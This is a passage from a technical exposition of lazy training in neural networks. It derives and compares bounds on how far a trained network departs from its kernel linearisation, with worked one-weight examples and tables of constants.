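Under the square loss, ∇R(y) − ∇R(ȳ) is simply y − ȳ. Instead of taking norms immediately, Chizat and colleagues differentiate half the squared gap:

½ · d/dt Δ² = −⟨(Σ(w(t)) − Σ(w0)) (y − y*), y − ȳ⟩ − ⟨Σ(w0)(y − ȳ), y − ȳ⟩.

The kernel Σ(w0) equals Dh(w0)Dh(w0)ᵀ, so ⟨Σ(w0)(y − ȳ), y − ȳ⟩ is the squared length of Dh(w0)ᵀ(y − ȳ) and cannot be negative. With the minus sign in front, it can only shrink the gap. This is the term that Grönwall's inequality had to treat as a source of exponential growth, and here one can simply drop it. What remains is the effect of the changed kernel, and dividing by Δ gives

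Δ'(t) ≤ ‖Σ(w(t)) − Σ(w0)‖ · ‖y(t) − y*‖.

Because the gap no longer appears on the right, integration is all that is left to do.

This is an instance of a more general principle. *Fundamental Limits of Sampling-Based Reachability* (2026), a paper on dynamical systems, uses the one-sided Lipschitz constant, a number μ with ⟨F(x) − F(y), x − y⟩ ≤ μ‖x − y‖² for the vector field F that drives the system. The distance between two solutions then grows by a factor of at most exp(μT) over time T. Unlike the ordinary Lipschitz constant, μ can be zero or negative. For the linearised output equation under the square loss, the smallest possible μ is −σ_min², which is never positive, while the ordinary constant is ‖Dh(w0)‖². The Grönwall argument above uses only the ordinary constant.

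Convexity of the loss alone does not preserve the sign in this calculation. For a strictly convex loss, the difference in gradients is at an angle of less than 90 degrees to y − ȳ, and multiplying by an invertible kernel turns it by less than 90 degrees again. Together the two turns can exceed 90 degrees, in which case the term pushes the outputs apart. This cannot happen with the square loss, because the difference in gradients points in the same direction as y − ȳ and only the kernel turns it.

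For the remaining steps, write D for the initial error ‖αh(w0) − y*‖. The distance ‖y(t) − y*‖ never grows under the square loss, so it stays at or below D. The weights' speed is therefore at most Lip(h)·D/α, and

‖w(t) − w0‖ ≤ t · Lip(h) · D/α.

The speed bound uses the Lipschitz constant on the ball of radius r, so we need to check that the weights stay in the ball until time T. Suppose they left earlier. The speed bound would hold until they left, so if α ≥ T · Lip(h) · D/r, they would have moved less than r by then, which contradicts their leaving the ball. Zhu (2026), in *Verifying and Strengthening Neural Tangent Kernel Theory*, had to spell out a similar first-exit argument to check a convergence proof for two-layer networks in the proof assistant Lean.

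Inserting the distance into the bound on the kernel's change gives Δ'(t) ≤ 2t · Lip(h)² · Lip(Dh) · D²/α, and integrating up to T gives

‖αh(w(T)) − αh̄(w̄(T))‖ ≤ T² · Lip(h)² · Lip(Dh) · ‖αh(w0) − y*‖²/α.

The bound grows quadratically with training time rather than exponentially. It also holds when h(w0) ≠ 0, although its right-hand side then grows with α.

### Counting in gradient steps

A training time has little meaning by itself, because scaling the model changes how much happens in one unit of it. Chizat and colleagues therefore introduce K = T · Lip(h)². Gradient descent on F_α with the square loss needs a step size of about 1/Lip(h)², so K is roughly the number of steps it takes to reach time T. In terms of K, and relative to the initial error, the bound becomes

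‖αh(w(T)) − αh̄(w̄(T))‖ / ‖αh(w0) − y*‖ ≤ K² · (1/α) · ‖αh(w0) − y*‖ · Lip(Dh)/Lip(h)².

Everything after K² is the inverse relative scale κ_αh from the previous section, with Lipschitz constants in place of the derivatives at w0. The theorem's bound for the whole run is therefore the single-step estimate multiplied by the square of the number of steps. To guarantee a relative error of 1% after 100 steps, κ_αh must be at most 10^-6. A model with κ_h = 1 and zero initial output then needs α = 10^6, which is large but far smaller than 10^43.

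The same argument bounds the weights. Integrating the difference between their velocities gives

‖w(T) − w̄(T)‖ ≤ (K²/α²) · (Lip(Dh)/Lip(h)³) · ‖αh(w0) − y*‖² · (1/2 + K/3).

Chizat and colleagues write 2 + 4K/3 in the last bracket, which is four times the value their integrals give. The upper bound still holds because the larger value only loosens it.

The bound does not depend on the smallest singular value σ_min, so it gives the same guarantee even when some of the model's eigenvalues are close to zero. A bound that required the slowest direction to be fitted would be useless for such a model. Chizat and colleagues consider this bound most informative for large or badly conditioned problems, where people usually stop training long before convergence.

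The factor K² still makes the bound much looser when the eigenvalues differ widely. On Jacot and colleagues' batch of handwritten digits, using the kernel's largest eigenvalue in place of Lip(h)², halving the gap along the second eigenvector takes K ≈ 29, by which point the theorem allows a relative error of about 860 times κ_αh. For the third eigenvector, K ≈ 41 and the factor is about 1,650.

### How loose is the bound?

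For the one-weight example, h(w) = w + w²/2 with target 1, both Lip(Dh) and the initial error are 1. With α = 100 and T = 1.6, a ball of radius about 0.016 is large enough, and on it Lip(h) is about 1.016. The square-loss bound is then 1.6² · 1.016²/100, or about 0.026. The true gap peaks at about this time and is 0.0032, about one-eighth of the bound.

One can trace the factor of eight to three simplifications in the proof:

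- The proof lets the weight move at its initial speed throughout, covering a distance of t/α. In fact it slows down as the error shrinks and covers about (1 − e^(−t))/α. Using the true distance lowers the estimate to 0.016.
- The proof keeps the error ‖y − y*‖ at its initial value of 1, but by T = 1.6 it has fallen to 0.2. Since a changed kernel matters only in proportion to the remaining error, this correction lowers the estimate to 0.0064.
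- The proof drops the term with the favourable sign, which in this example continually pulls the outputs back together. Putting it back gives 0.0032.

The difference between the bounds and the true gap grows with time, because the true gap peaks and then closes while the bounds keep rising. The table uses α = 100 and shows the bound for general losses, with the constants C1 and C2 above, and the bound for the square loss.

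| Training time T | Bound for general losses | Bound for the square loss | Largest true gap up to T |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.6 | 0.071 | 0.026 | 0.0032 |
| 5 | 4.7 | 0.28 | 0.0032 |
| 10 | about 1,000 | 1.2 | 0.0032 |

Neither path's error can grow under the square loss, so the gap cannot exceed twice the initial error, which is 2 here. The general bound is already useless at T = 5, and the square-loss bound is nearly useless at T = 10, by which time the network has fitted its target to within 0.00004.

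The error bound is easy to tighten somewhat at long training times. The distance bound t · Lip(h) · D/α grows in proportion to time, but the energy bound √(t·R0)/α grows only with its square root and is smaller once K exceeds 1/2. Boix-Adserà and Littwin show that using the energy bound in the same proof replaces T² with T^(3/2), which at T = 10 lowers the bound in the example from 1.2 to 0.30. Their main theorem, which needs a different proof, reduces the growth to T and removes Lip(h).

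## How long can training run before the approximation fails?

Under the square loss, the approximation holds for a time that grows in proportion to α. Boix-Adserà and Littwin proved this in 2023, along with a matching example which shows that no better rate is possible for smooth models in general. Their upper bound is

‖αh(w(T)) − αh̄(w̄(T))‖ ≤ min(6κ_T·√R0, √(8R0)), where κ_T = T · Lip(Dh) · √R0/α.

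R0 is the initial loss ½‖αh(w0) − y*‖², so the initial error has length √(2R0). The horizon ratio κ_T is a measure of training time relative to the output scale. The second term in the minimum is the trivial bound, twice the length of the initial error. It is the smaller term once κ_T exceeds about 0.47, so the theorem is informative only below that value.

The error bound requires the derivative Dh to be Lipschitz on a ball of some radius ρ around w0, and T to be at most α²ρ²/R0. Up to that time, the energy bound from the previous section, √(T·R0)/α, keeps the weights inside the ball. This limit on T grows as α², while the error bound is informative only up to times that grow as α, so the limit does not matter for large α. Neither the number of weights nor the number of training examples appears in the error bound.

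If R0 stays fixed as α grows, for instance because h(w0) = 0, doubling α doubles the time over which the error is guaranteed to stay below a given level. Under the T² bound of Chizat and colleagues, doubling that time required quadrupling α.

### How much the new bound gains

In the same notation, the older bound is 2T · Lip(h)² · κ_T · √R0. (Boix-Adserà and Littwin quote half this value because their summary uses √R0 for the length of the initial error.) The new bound is smaller once T · Lip(h)² exceeds 3, after about three gradient steps. For K steps, the older bound on the relative error was K² times the inverse relative scale κ_αh, and the new one is 3K times κ_αh. For a model with κ_h = 1 and zero initial output, guaranteeing a relative error of at most 1% after 100 steps required α = 1,000,000 under the older bound and requires α = 30,000 under the new one. On the batch of handwritten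 digits from Jacot and colleagues, halving the gap along the third eigenvector takes about 41 steps, for which the factor multiplying κ_αh is about 1,650 in the older bound and about 120 in the new one.

This bound also no longer contains the constant Lip(h). Suppose we add a second weight u, with its own output 10u and target 0, to the one-weight example h(w) = w + w²/2. The first output evolves exactly as before, and the second is linear, so it agrees with its linearisation at all times. The gap and κ_T are unchanged, but the older bound becomes a hundred times larger because Lip(h) is now about 10.

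### Why the error grows only linearly

Take a model with a single output whose derivative has length a, so that a fraction exp(−a²t) of the error is left at time t. If the derivative had length a + δ instead, this fraction would change by about 2atδ · exp(−a²t). The change is small when a is large, because the error is already almost gone, and when a is small, because of the factor a. It is largest at a = 1/√(2t), where training has only partly fitted the output, and there it is 0.86·√t·δ. The effect of δ cannot exceed this however large a is, which is why Lip(h) drops out. The older proof bounded the change in the kernel by 2·Lip(h)·δ and applied that bound to the whole initial error throughout training.

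Boix-Adserà and Littwin first carry this over to matrices in a simplified setting. They replace the network's changing kernel by the one it has at the final time T, and let that kernel act from the start. Write A for Dh(w0)ᵀ and B for the change Dh(w(T))ᵀ − Dh(w0)ᵀ. The initial kernel is then AᵀA, the final kernel is (A + B)ᵀ(A + B), and both runs have exact solutions as matrix exponentials. The exponentials satisfy

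‖exp(−(A + B)ᵀ(A + B)t) − exp(−AᵀAt)‖ ≤ 2‖B‖√t.

The proof goes from A to A + B through the matrices A + ζB, with ζ running from 0 to 1, and bounds how fast the exponential changes with ζ. That rate is the sum of two integrals. Each contains the product of A + ζB, or its transpose, with an exponential over a time t' ≤ t. This product has norm at most 1/√(2et'), by the same trade-off as in the single-output case. Integrating over t' from 0 to t bounds each integral by √(2t/e)·‖B‖, so the total is at most 1.72·‖B‖√t, and the lemma rounds the constant up to 2.

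The energy bound limits the change in the derivative to ‖B‖ ≤ Lip(Dh)·√(T·R0)/α. Inserting this at t = T and multiplying by the initial error √(2R0) bounds the gap by 2κ_T·√(2R0). The bound is linear in T because one factor of √T comes from the distance the weights can travel and the other from the exponentials.

The real kernel changes all the time. Its final value is a natural stand-in, since by then it has had the longest time to drift, but a proof has to follow it along the whole path. One can cut the run into short intervals, hold the kernel fixed during each, and multiply the exponentials in order. As the intervals shrink, the result approaches what mathematicians call a product integral, which is a standard tool in quantum mechanics. Kernels at different times generally do not commute, so the product does not collapse into a single exponential. Known results on product integrals were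 not enough, and Boix-Adserà and Littwin proved a new one: the two evolutions differ by at most

(largest change in Dh) · (2√T + 3T·V),

where V is the total variation of Dh along the path, which also counts changes that later reverse. The energy bound limits the length of the weights' path as well as their distance from the start. Both V and the largest change in Dh are therefore at most Lip(Dh)·√(T·R0)/α, and the gap is at most (2κ_T + 3κ_T²)·√(2R0). The first term is the result for the frozen kernel. The second is the price of letting the kernel move, and it is negligible when κ_T is small.

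The constant 6 in the theorem is a convenient rounding of this expression. In the one-weight example with α = 100 and T = 10, the theorem gives 0.30, the unrounded expression gives 0.16, and the older bound gives 1.2.

### A model that shows the rate is right

For any choice of α, T, Lip(Dh) and R0, Boix-Adserà and Littwin construct a model with one weight whose gap at time T is at least ⅕·min(κ_T, 1)·√R0. The model is

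h(w) = aw + bw²/2, with a = 1/√T and b = Lip(Dh).

The weight starts at 0, and the target is y* = √(2R0). The kernel is (a + bw)², which equals a² + 2b·h(w). If we measure the output as a fraction u of the target and time as a fraction s of T, the output equation becomes

du/ds = (1 + 2√2·κ_T·u)(1 − u), with u = 0 at s = 0.

All four quantities now affect the equation only through κ_T. The equation is the same as in the earlier one-weight example, with c = 2√2·κ_T in place of 2/α, so its solution at s = 1 is (e^(1+c) − 1)/(e^(1+c) + c). The linearised model reaches 1 − 1/e, or 63.2% of the target, for any κ_T. The network reaches 67.0% at κ_T = 0.1 and 92.2% at κ_T = 1. Multiplying the differences between the network and the linearised model by the target, √2·√R0, gives the gaps in the table, where every entry is in units of √R0.

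| κ_T | Guaranteed minimum gap | Actual gap at time T | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.002 | 0.0054 | 0.06 |
| 0.1 | 0.02 | 0.054 | 0.6 |
| 1 | 0.2 | 0.41 | 2.83 |
| 10 | 0.2 | 0.52 | 2.83 |

For small κ_T, the actual gap is about 0.54κ_T·√R0, roughly an eleventh of the upper bound. A sharper proof might reduce the constant 6, but it could not replace T/α with something that grows more slowly with T. At κ_T = 10 the network has finished training while its linearisation still has 37% of the way to go, so the gap levels off at 0.52. Boix-Adserà and Littwin leave open how models in general behave when α is large but T is larger still.

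When a = 1/√T, the linearised model is partway through fitting its target at time T, and its weight has moved 0.89·√(T·R0)/α, almost the maximum allowed by the energy bound.

But a and b were chosen to suit T. If we fix them and keep training, the gap peaks and then closes, as in the earlier example. The gap of a single fixed model can keep growing in proportion to T only if some outputs are still unfitted at every stage. For example, suppose a model has three outputs, each with its own weight w and the form a·w + w²/2, where a² is 1, 0.1 and 0.01 respectively. All targets are 1, all weights start at 0, and α = 10,000.

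| Training time T | Actual gap at time T | Newer bound | Older bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.00003 | 0.0009 | 0.0003 |
| 10 | 0.0003 | 0.009 | 0.03 |
| 100 | 0.0027 | 0.09 | 3 |
| 1,000 | 0.000007 | 0.9 | 300 |

Up to T = 100, the gap grows tenfold each time T increases tenfold, because a slower output becomes the main source of error. By T = 1,000, training has fitted even the slowest output, and the gap has almost vanished. A bound that ignores the smallest eigenvalue cannot reflect this final drop. Boix-Adserà and Littwin ignore that eigenvalue on purpose, pointing to the image classifiers that Chizat and colleagues trained in the lazy regime, whose eigenvalues were so widely spread that training took a very long time to converge.

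### What the bound means for a wide network

Boix-Adserà and Littwin apply their theorem to a network with one hidden layer of n neurons,

f(x) = (1/√n) · Σ a_i · σ(√n·⟨x, u_i⟩),

where σ is a smooth, bounded activation function such as the sigmoid. All weights start at random values between −1/√n and 1/√n. The output weights a_i are themselves of order 1/√n, so in effect the sum is divided by n. This is the mean-field scaling, under which a network does not become lazy just by being wide, and laziness has to come from α. If the inputs and targets are bounded, Lip(Dh) stays bounded as n grows, and the error is at most C·min(T/α, 1), where the constant C does not depend on the width.

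Under the NTK scaling the network's output is √n times larger, which amounts to setting α = √n. The error bound becomes C·T/√n. Boix-Adserà and Littwin describe the approximation as valid up to a time of order n, and the theorem does apply for that long. But once T exceeds √n the bound is no better than the trivial one, so it guarantees a small error only for T well below √n. Keeping the same bound while training twice as long requires four times the width. Keeping T/√n at 0.1 until T = 100 requires a million neurons. The older bound would require keeping T²/√n at 0.1, which takes ten billion.

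Geiger and colleagues found that the length of the linear phase in deep networks was proportional to α√n, which fits this dependence because their α multiplied a network that already had the NTK scaling.

The corollary's constant C also depends on R0, so αh(w0) has to stay bounded. It does for typical random weights when α = √n, but for larger α the network needs a zero-output initialisation. The published proof that Lip(Dh) is bounded also omits a factor of √n in one term. With the factor restored, the bound holds only while every output weight stays of order 1/√n. Gradient flow moves each output weight by at most a constant times T/(α√n), so the weights stay of that order for T up to order α. Beyond that, the corollary gives only the trivial bound, so it still holds.

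### Losses other than the square loss

The theorem's proof relies on the square loss, for which the error obeys a linear equation. Boix-Adserà and Littwin ask whether an α that grows only polynomially with T is enough for other losses. The discussion above left this question open for convex losses, but a short argument shows that such an α is enough.

Convexity did not help in comparing the outputs, but it does help if we compare the weights of the two runs, because no kernel gets in the way. The linearised objective F̄_α is a convex function of the weights, since h̄ is linear in them, and two gradient flows on the same convex function never move apart. The network follows the gradient of F_α instead, so its weights can separate from those of the linearised model only as fast as the two gradients differ at the network's own position:

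d/dt ‖w − w̄‖ ≤ ‖∇F_α(w) − ∇F̄_α(w)‖.

Near w0 the two gradients are almost equal. With the energy bound for the distance and M for the Lipschitz constant of ∇R, the right-hand side is at most

(Lip(Dh)·R0/α²) · (√(2Mt) + ½·M·‖Dh(w0)‖·t).

Integrating up to T bounds the gap between the weights. Multiplying by α·‖Dh(w0)‖ turns it into a gap between outputs, and the curvature of the network adds at most ½·Lip(Dh)·T·R0/α. Altogether,

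‖αh(w(T)) − αh̄(w̄(T))‖ ≤ (T · Lip(Dh) · R0/α) · (½ + 0.95·√k + k/4),

where k = M·‖Dh(w0)‖²·T is roughly the number of gradient steps. For long runs the bound grows as T², so an α proportional to T² is enough for any non-negative convex loss with a Lipschitz gradient, including cross-entropy. The smallest singular value of Dh(w0) does not appear. In the one-weight example with α = 100 and T = 10, the bound is 0.30, where the exponential bound for general losses gave about 1,000. The argument does not show whether T² can be reduced to T, as it can for the square loss.

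*Generalization Bound of Gradient Flow through Training Trajectory and Data-dependent Kernel* (2025) similarly compares the weights of two runs that start from the same initialization and train on slightly different data. If the loss is convex in the weights, the distance between the runs grows at most linearly with time. If the loss is strongly convex, meaning that it curves upwards everywhere by at least a fixed amount, the distance stays below a fixed limit. Without convexity, the bound on the distance grows exponentially with time.

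A penalty on the weights can supply strong convexity. *The Neural Tangent Kernel for Classification* adds ½β‖w − w0‖², with β > 0, to the objectives of both the network and its linearisation. If the loss is convex and its gradient is bounded wherever the loss is below a fixed level, then with high probability over the initial weights, the error at every input stays below a constant times (log n)^c/√n at all times, where c depends only on the architecture. However, the penalty pulls the weights back towards their start and generally prevents an exact fit. Without it, the same theorem requires the loss to have strictly positive curvature and a squared gradient comparable to the amount by which the loss can still fall.

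For training with random noise, *Convergence of Stochastic Gradient Langevin Dynamics in the Lazy Training Regime* (2025) shows that, as long as the runs of the network and its linear approximation both stay lazy, the probability that their weights differ by more than ε is at most of order 1/(εα). Typical differences in the weights are then of order 1/α or smaller. Gradient flow over a fixed time keeps this difference to order 1/α². The bound for noisy training is weaker, so it does not by itself show that the outputs of the two noisy runs agree.

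## When does the approximation hold for all time?

The bounds for a fixed training time keep growing with T, even though the true gap often peaks and then closes. A bound that holds for all time has to use the fact that training converges, so Chizat and colleagues add one assumption about the loss and one about the model.

The loss R has to be strongly convex, meaning that for some μ > 0 and any two outputs y and z,

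⟨∇R(y) − ∇R(z), y − z⟩ ≥ μ‖y − z‖².

Such a loss has exactly one minimiser y*, and its gradient grows at least in proportion to the distance from y*. M is still the Lipschitz constant of the gradient, and for the square loss μ = M = 1. Cross-entropy with ordinary labels is not such a loss because it has no finite minimiser. *Divergence of Empirical Neural Tangent Kernel in Classification Problems* (2025) shows that, under cross-entropy, the distance between a network's kernel and its infinite-width limit does not shrink to zero as the width grows.

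The model has to start with σ_min > 0, meaning that no training example's gradient is a linear combination of the others'. The linearised model can then fit any targets, which is why Telgarsky's *Deep learning theory lecture notes* call this condition a "representation assumption". The condition requires at least as many weights as outputs.

Chizat and colleagues then define

C0 = σ_min³ / (32 · (M/μ)^(3/2) · ‖Dh(w0)‖ · Lip(Dh)).

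If ‖h(w0)‖ ≤ C0 and α > ‖y*‖/C0, then for every t ≥ 0,

‖αh(w(t)) − y*‖ ≤ √(M/μ) · ‖αh(w0) − y*‖ · exp(−μσ_min²t/4).

If in addition h(w0) = 0, the following bounds hold uniformly over all t ≥ 0 as α grows:

‖w(t) − w0‖ = O(1/α)

‖αh(w(t)) − αh̄(w̄(t))‖ = O(1/α)

‖w(t) − w̄(t)‖ = O(log α/α²).

### A loop that closes on itself

The proof starts with a ball around w0 of radius r0 = σ_min/(2Lip(Dh)). Inside this ball, the derivative differs from Dh(w0) by at most σ_min/2, so its smallest singular value is at least σ_min/2 and the smallest eigenvalue of the kernel is at least σ_min²/4.

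As long as the weights are in the ball, the loss falls exponentially. By the output equation,

d/dt R(y) = −⟨∇R(y), Σ(w)∇R(y)⟩ ≤ −(σ_min²/4) · ‖∇R(y)‖²,

and strong convexity gives ‖∇R(y)‖² ≥ 2μ(R(y) − R(y*)). The excess loss R(y) − R(y*) thus shrinks at least as fast as exp(−μσ_min²t/2). Converting losses into distances halves the exponent and costs the factor √(M/μ).

The weights move at speed (1/α)·‖Dh(w)ᵀ∇R(y)‖, which is at most (2M/α)·‖Dh(w0)‖·‖y − y*‖ inside the ball. This speed now decays exponentially, so its integral over all time is finite. Writing D for the initial error ‖αh(w0) − y*‖ again, we get

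‖w(t) − w0‖ ≤ 8 · (M/μ)^(3/2) · ‖Dh(w0)‖ · D / (α·σ_min²).

The two conditions of the theorem make D smaller than 2αC0, which makes this distance smaller than r0.

The bound on the distance assumes that the weights are in the ball, so we need to show that they never leave it. Suppose they first reach the boundary at some time T. Every estimate holds up to T, so at T the distance from w0 is strictly less than r0, which contradicts being on the boundary. The weights therefore never reach the boundary, and the estimates hold for all time.

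Random noise in training could push the weights out of the ball. *Convergence of Stochastic Gradient Langevin Dynamics in the Lazy Training Regime* treats the exit time as a random variable and proves that for large enough α it is infinite with high probability. The proof assumes that the noise, which models the random choice of training examples, vanishes at a minimiser, and that the curvature of the loss is bounded relative to its value. Both assumptions matter, since noise that never dies down, such as the label noise of Zhang and colleagues, eventually drives the weights away from their start.

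### How large does α have to be?

For the one-weight example h(w) = w + w²/2 with target 1, every constant in C0 is 1 except the 32, so the theorem requires α > 32. The network fits this target for every positive α. This comparison slightly overstates how loose the condition is, because the condition depends only on the size of the target and must also cover a target of −1. The network's lowest possible output is −α/2, so it can reach −1 only if α is at least 2.

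Most of the difference between 2 and 32 comes from the distance bound, which combines the fastest possible movement of the weights with the slowest possible decay of the error. Bartlett, Montanari and Rakhlin, in *Deep learning* (2021), a survey of its statistical theory, give a condition for the square loss that avoids this. One can derive it by comparing the two speeds at the same moment. With r = y − y* for the current error, the weights move at speed ‖Dh(w)ᵀr‖/α, and the length of r falls at rate ‖Dh(w)ᵀr‖²/‖r‖. Dividing one by the other, each unit of error removed costs a movement of

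‖r‖ / (α‖Dh(w)ᵀr‖) ≤ 2/(α·σ_min)

inside the ball. The whole run can therefore cover a distance of at most 2D/(α·σ_min). This is less than r0 if

α > 4 · Lip(Dh) · D/σ_min²,

which is α > 4 in the example. The same comparison works for other strongly convex losses if one tracks the square root of the excess loss. It adds a factor √(M/μ), where the original theorem has (M/μ)^(3/2).

We can remove the remaining factor of 2 by not fixing the smallest singular value at half its initial size. After the weights have travelled a distance s, it is still at least σ_min − Lip(Dh)·s. Removing error then gets more expensive as the weights move, but the run has enough room if

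α > 2 · Lip(Dh) · D/σ_min².

For the one-weight example this gives exactly 2, so no condition that uses only these three constants can be weaker.

When the initial output is not zero, D grows with α, and for large α this condition becomes ‖h(w0)‖ < σ_min²/(2Lip(Dh)). In the example the limit is 0.5, which is why the model that started at 0.6 could not fit its target. A model that starts at 0.4 can fit it for every large α, but its weight still has to move to about −0.55, and its kernel falls to a fifth of its initial value. A run can therefore converge exponentially to zero training loss without being lazy.

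### Why the gap stays small for ever

Once the kernel stays close to its initial value, the outputs should stay close too, but small differences could still accumulate over an infinite run. Chizat and colleagues rule this out with a stability lemma. Let G be the largest value of ‖(Σ(w(t)) − Σ(w0))∇R(y(t))‖ during training, which is the greatest speed at which the change in the kernel can separate the two output paths. Then for all t,

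‖y(t) − ȳ(t)‖ ≤ G · ‖Dh(w0)‖ / (μ·σ_min³).

For losses other than the square loss, even an unchanged kernel can push the outputs apart. The proof avoids this problem by changing coordinates to z = Σ(w0)^(−1/2)·y. In these coordinates, the linearised run is ordinary gradient flow on the function Q(z) = R(Σ(w0)^(1/2)·z), which is strongly convex with constant μσ_min². Two gradient flows on such a function approach each other at a rate of at least μσ_min². The network follows the same flow except for an extra velocity of at most G/σ_min, caused by the change in its kernel. The distance δ between the two runs, measured in z, therefore satisfies

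δ' ≤ −μσ_min²·δ + G/σ_min, with δ(0) = 0.

When δ reaches G/(μσ_min³), the right-hand side is zero, so δ cannot grow past this value. Going back to the original coordinates multiplies distances by at most ‖Dh(w0)‖, which gives the lemma.

The distance bound makes G O(1/α), as in the argument for a fixed time, and the theorem's O(1/α) bound on the outputs follows.

In the one-weight example, the kernel changes by 2y/α and the gradient is y − 1, so G, the maximum of 2y(1 − y)/α, is 0.5/α. All the other constants are 1. The lemma therefore bounds the gap by 0.5/α for all time, and the true maximum gap is about 0.324/α. At α = 100 the lemma gives a bound of 0.005, while the bound of Boix-Adserà and Littwin gives 0.30 at T = 10.

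### Where the logarithm comes from

The weights of the two runs separate at a speed of at most

(1/α) · (‖Dh(w) − Dh(w0)‖·‖∇R(y)‖ + ‖Dh(w0)‖·‖∇R(y) − ∇R(ȳ)‖).

The first product decays exponentially, and its integral over all time is O(1/α). The stability lemma bounds the second product only by a constant of order 1/α, whose integral over all time is infinite. Chizat and colleagues therefore use the lemma only until t0 = 4·log α/(μσ_min²). This first period contributes t0 times O(1/α), which is O(log α/α). After t0, both gradients are so small that their sum contributes only O(1/α).

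But the gap also closes, and using this removes the logarithm. For the square loss, let S be the largest change in the kernel during training, which is O(1/α), and let c = σ_min²/4. The argument for fixed training times dropped a term that pulls the outputs together. Keeping it gives

Δ' ≤ −σ_min²·Δ + S·D·e^(−ct),

where Δ is the gap between the outputs. Multiplying by e^(ct) and integrating gives

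Δ(t) ≤ S · D · t · e^(−ct).

The integral of t·e^(−ct) over all time is 1/c², so the weights of the two runs never differ by more than O(1/α²). The factor t also appears in the actual gap, which in the one-weight example is close to (2/α)·t·e^(−t) at late times. The same calculation works for other strongly convex losses in the coordinates z, so the logarithm is unnecessary anywhere in the theorem.

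Bartlett, Montanari and Rakhlin also have a bound without the logarithm for the square loss. In the notation used here, it is

‖w(t) − w̄(t)‖ ≤ 180 · Lip(Dh) · ‖Dh(w0)‖² · D² / (α²·σ_min⁵).

The bound has the right power of α, but its constant is larger than necessary. In the one-weight example, the bound is 180/α², while the final weights differ by about 0.5/α².

### Inputs outside the training set

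The theorem compares outputs on the training examples, but a trained network is mostly useful on other inputs. Let f(w, x) be the model's output at an input x, and f̄(w, x) its linearisation in the weights. Chizat and colleagues consider a set of inputs on which the derivative of f with respect to the weights has length at most B1 at w0 and Lipschitz constant at most B2. As over a fixed training time, the network's curvature and the gap between the weights both contribute to the difference in predictions:

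|αf(w, x) − αf̄(w̄, x)| ≤ ½·α·B2·‖w − w0‖² + α·B1·‖w − w̄‖.

Their printed proof has a slip in the curvature term, where it uses the distance ‖w − w̄‖ between the two runs. The Taylor expansion is centred at w0, so the term should use ‖w − w0‖, which is larger, of order 1/α. The conclusion still holds, because α times the square of 1/α is 1/α. The predictions differ by O(log α/α) if the weight bound includes the logarithm, and by O(1/α) if it doesn't.

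To add inputs to the one-weight example, we can set f(w, x) = xw + x²w²/2 and train on the single input x = 1. At the end of training with α = 100, the network and the linearised model agree on that input. At x = 2 the network predicts 2.01 and the linearised model 2, and at x = 10 they predict 10.45 and 10. The effects of curvature and of the different weights cancel on the training input once training has converged, but they generally do not cancel on other inputs, so a gap can remain there after training. In this example the gap is close to (x² − x)/(2α), which has no upper limit over all x. The result therefore needs a set of inputs on which B1 and B2 are finite.

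Bartlett, Montanari and Rakhlin prove an O(1/α) bound on the root-mean-square difference over randomly drawn inputs, again for all t, so the bound also applies to the fully trained network. Training the linearised model leads to the weights closest to w0 among all those with which it fits the data exactly. For large α, the trained network's predictions are therefore close to those of the linearised model with these weights.

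### When the model cannot fit every target

If σ_min is zero, for instance because there are more outputs than weights, the linearised model cannot fit every target. This is always the case for the loss averaged over all possible inputs, since a finite number of weights cannot reproduce every function. Chizat and colleagues show that lazy training still converges in this case if the loss is strongly convex, h(w0) = 0 and the derivative Dh(w) has the same rank for all w near w0. For α above some threshold, gradient flow converges exponentially to a local minimum of the loss, at a rate that becomes independent of α as α grows.

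Because the rank is a constant q, the outputs the model can produce near w0 form a smooth q-dimensional surface. In coordinates that flatten this surface, the loss is the original strongly convex function plus a correction from the surface's curvature, which shrinks like 1/α. For large α the loss is therefore strongly convex on the surface, and the earlier closed-loop argument applies there. The theorem has no explicit constants, and it does not compare the run with its linearisation. Chizat and colleagues expect a similar comparison to hold, but proving it would take more differential geometry.

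The local minimum can be much worse than the global one. For example, the outputs of h(w) = (sin w, sin 2w) trace a figure of eight that passes through the origin at w = 0 and again at w = π. Suppose the target is (−1, 2) and training starts at w = 0. For large α, training can only move the output along the line through the origin and (1, 2), and it stops near (0.6, 1.2) with a loss of about 1.6, down from 2.5. The model would fit the target almost perfectly at w = π + 1/α, but a lazy run stays near w = 0.

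Chizat and colleagues saw something similar when they trained 50 neurons on 100-dimensional inputs, drawing fresh examples at every step. Runs with large initial weights got stuck, while runs with small ones did well. For sizes in between, the loss was still falling slowly when training stopped.

The rank condition holds for most starting points, but pairing neurons to get a zero initial output generally violates it. Two copies with identical weights have the same derivatives up to sign, so the rank is lower at the start than after the copies separate. Consider g(w) = (w, w²/2) with target (1, 1). Starting at w = 0, this model satisfies the condition and ends near (1, 0) when α is large. The paired model g(w_a) − g(w_b), with both weights starting at 0, also gets close to (1, 0) quickly. By then the two weights differ by about 1/α, which gives the second output a small gradient. That output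 reaches half its target at about t = α², and training ends with an exact fit and both weights close to 1. The linearised model never moves the second output, so for every α the gap between its output and the paired model's eventually approaches 1.

Subtracting the initial output leaves the rank unchanged and avoids this problem. The 50-neuron experiment used paired neurons, so the theorem does not strictly cover it. However, an escape that takes a time of order α² may not show up in a run of ordinary length. None of this affects the theorem for σ_min > 0, because a full-rank derivative keeps full rank under small changes.

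### The price of a small σ_min

Even when σ_min is positive, it can be so small that the theorem requires a very large α. For the square loss and a zero initial output, the original threshold is 32 · (‖Dh(w0)‖/σ_min)³ times the inverse relative scale κ_h, with Lip(Dh) as the measure of curvature. In Jacot and colleagues' experiment on handwritten digits, the largest eigenvalue of the kernel on a batch of 512 images was about 59 times the third largest. If the third were also the smallest, α would have to exceed about 14,000·κ_h. The remaining 509 eigenvalues were no larger than the third, so the threshold is at least that high.

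The table compares the conditions on α for the one-weight example and for the earlier model with three outputs a·w + w²/2, where a² is 1, 0.1 and 0.01. The three-output model has σ_min = 0.1 and an initial error of √3.

| Condition for the square loss, zero initial output | Formula | One weight | Three outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chizat and colleagues | 32·‖Dh(w0)‖·Lip(Dh)·D/σ_min³ | 32 | 55,000 |
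| *Deep learning theory lecture notes* | 24·‖Dh(w0)‖·Lip(Dh)·D/σ_min³ | 24 | 42,000 |
| Bartlett, Montanari and Rakhlin | 4·Lip(Dh)·D/σ_min² | 4 | 690 |
| With a gradually shrinking singular value | 2·Lip(Dh)·D/σ_min² | 2 | 350 |

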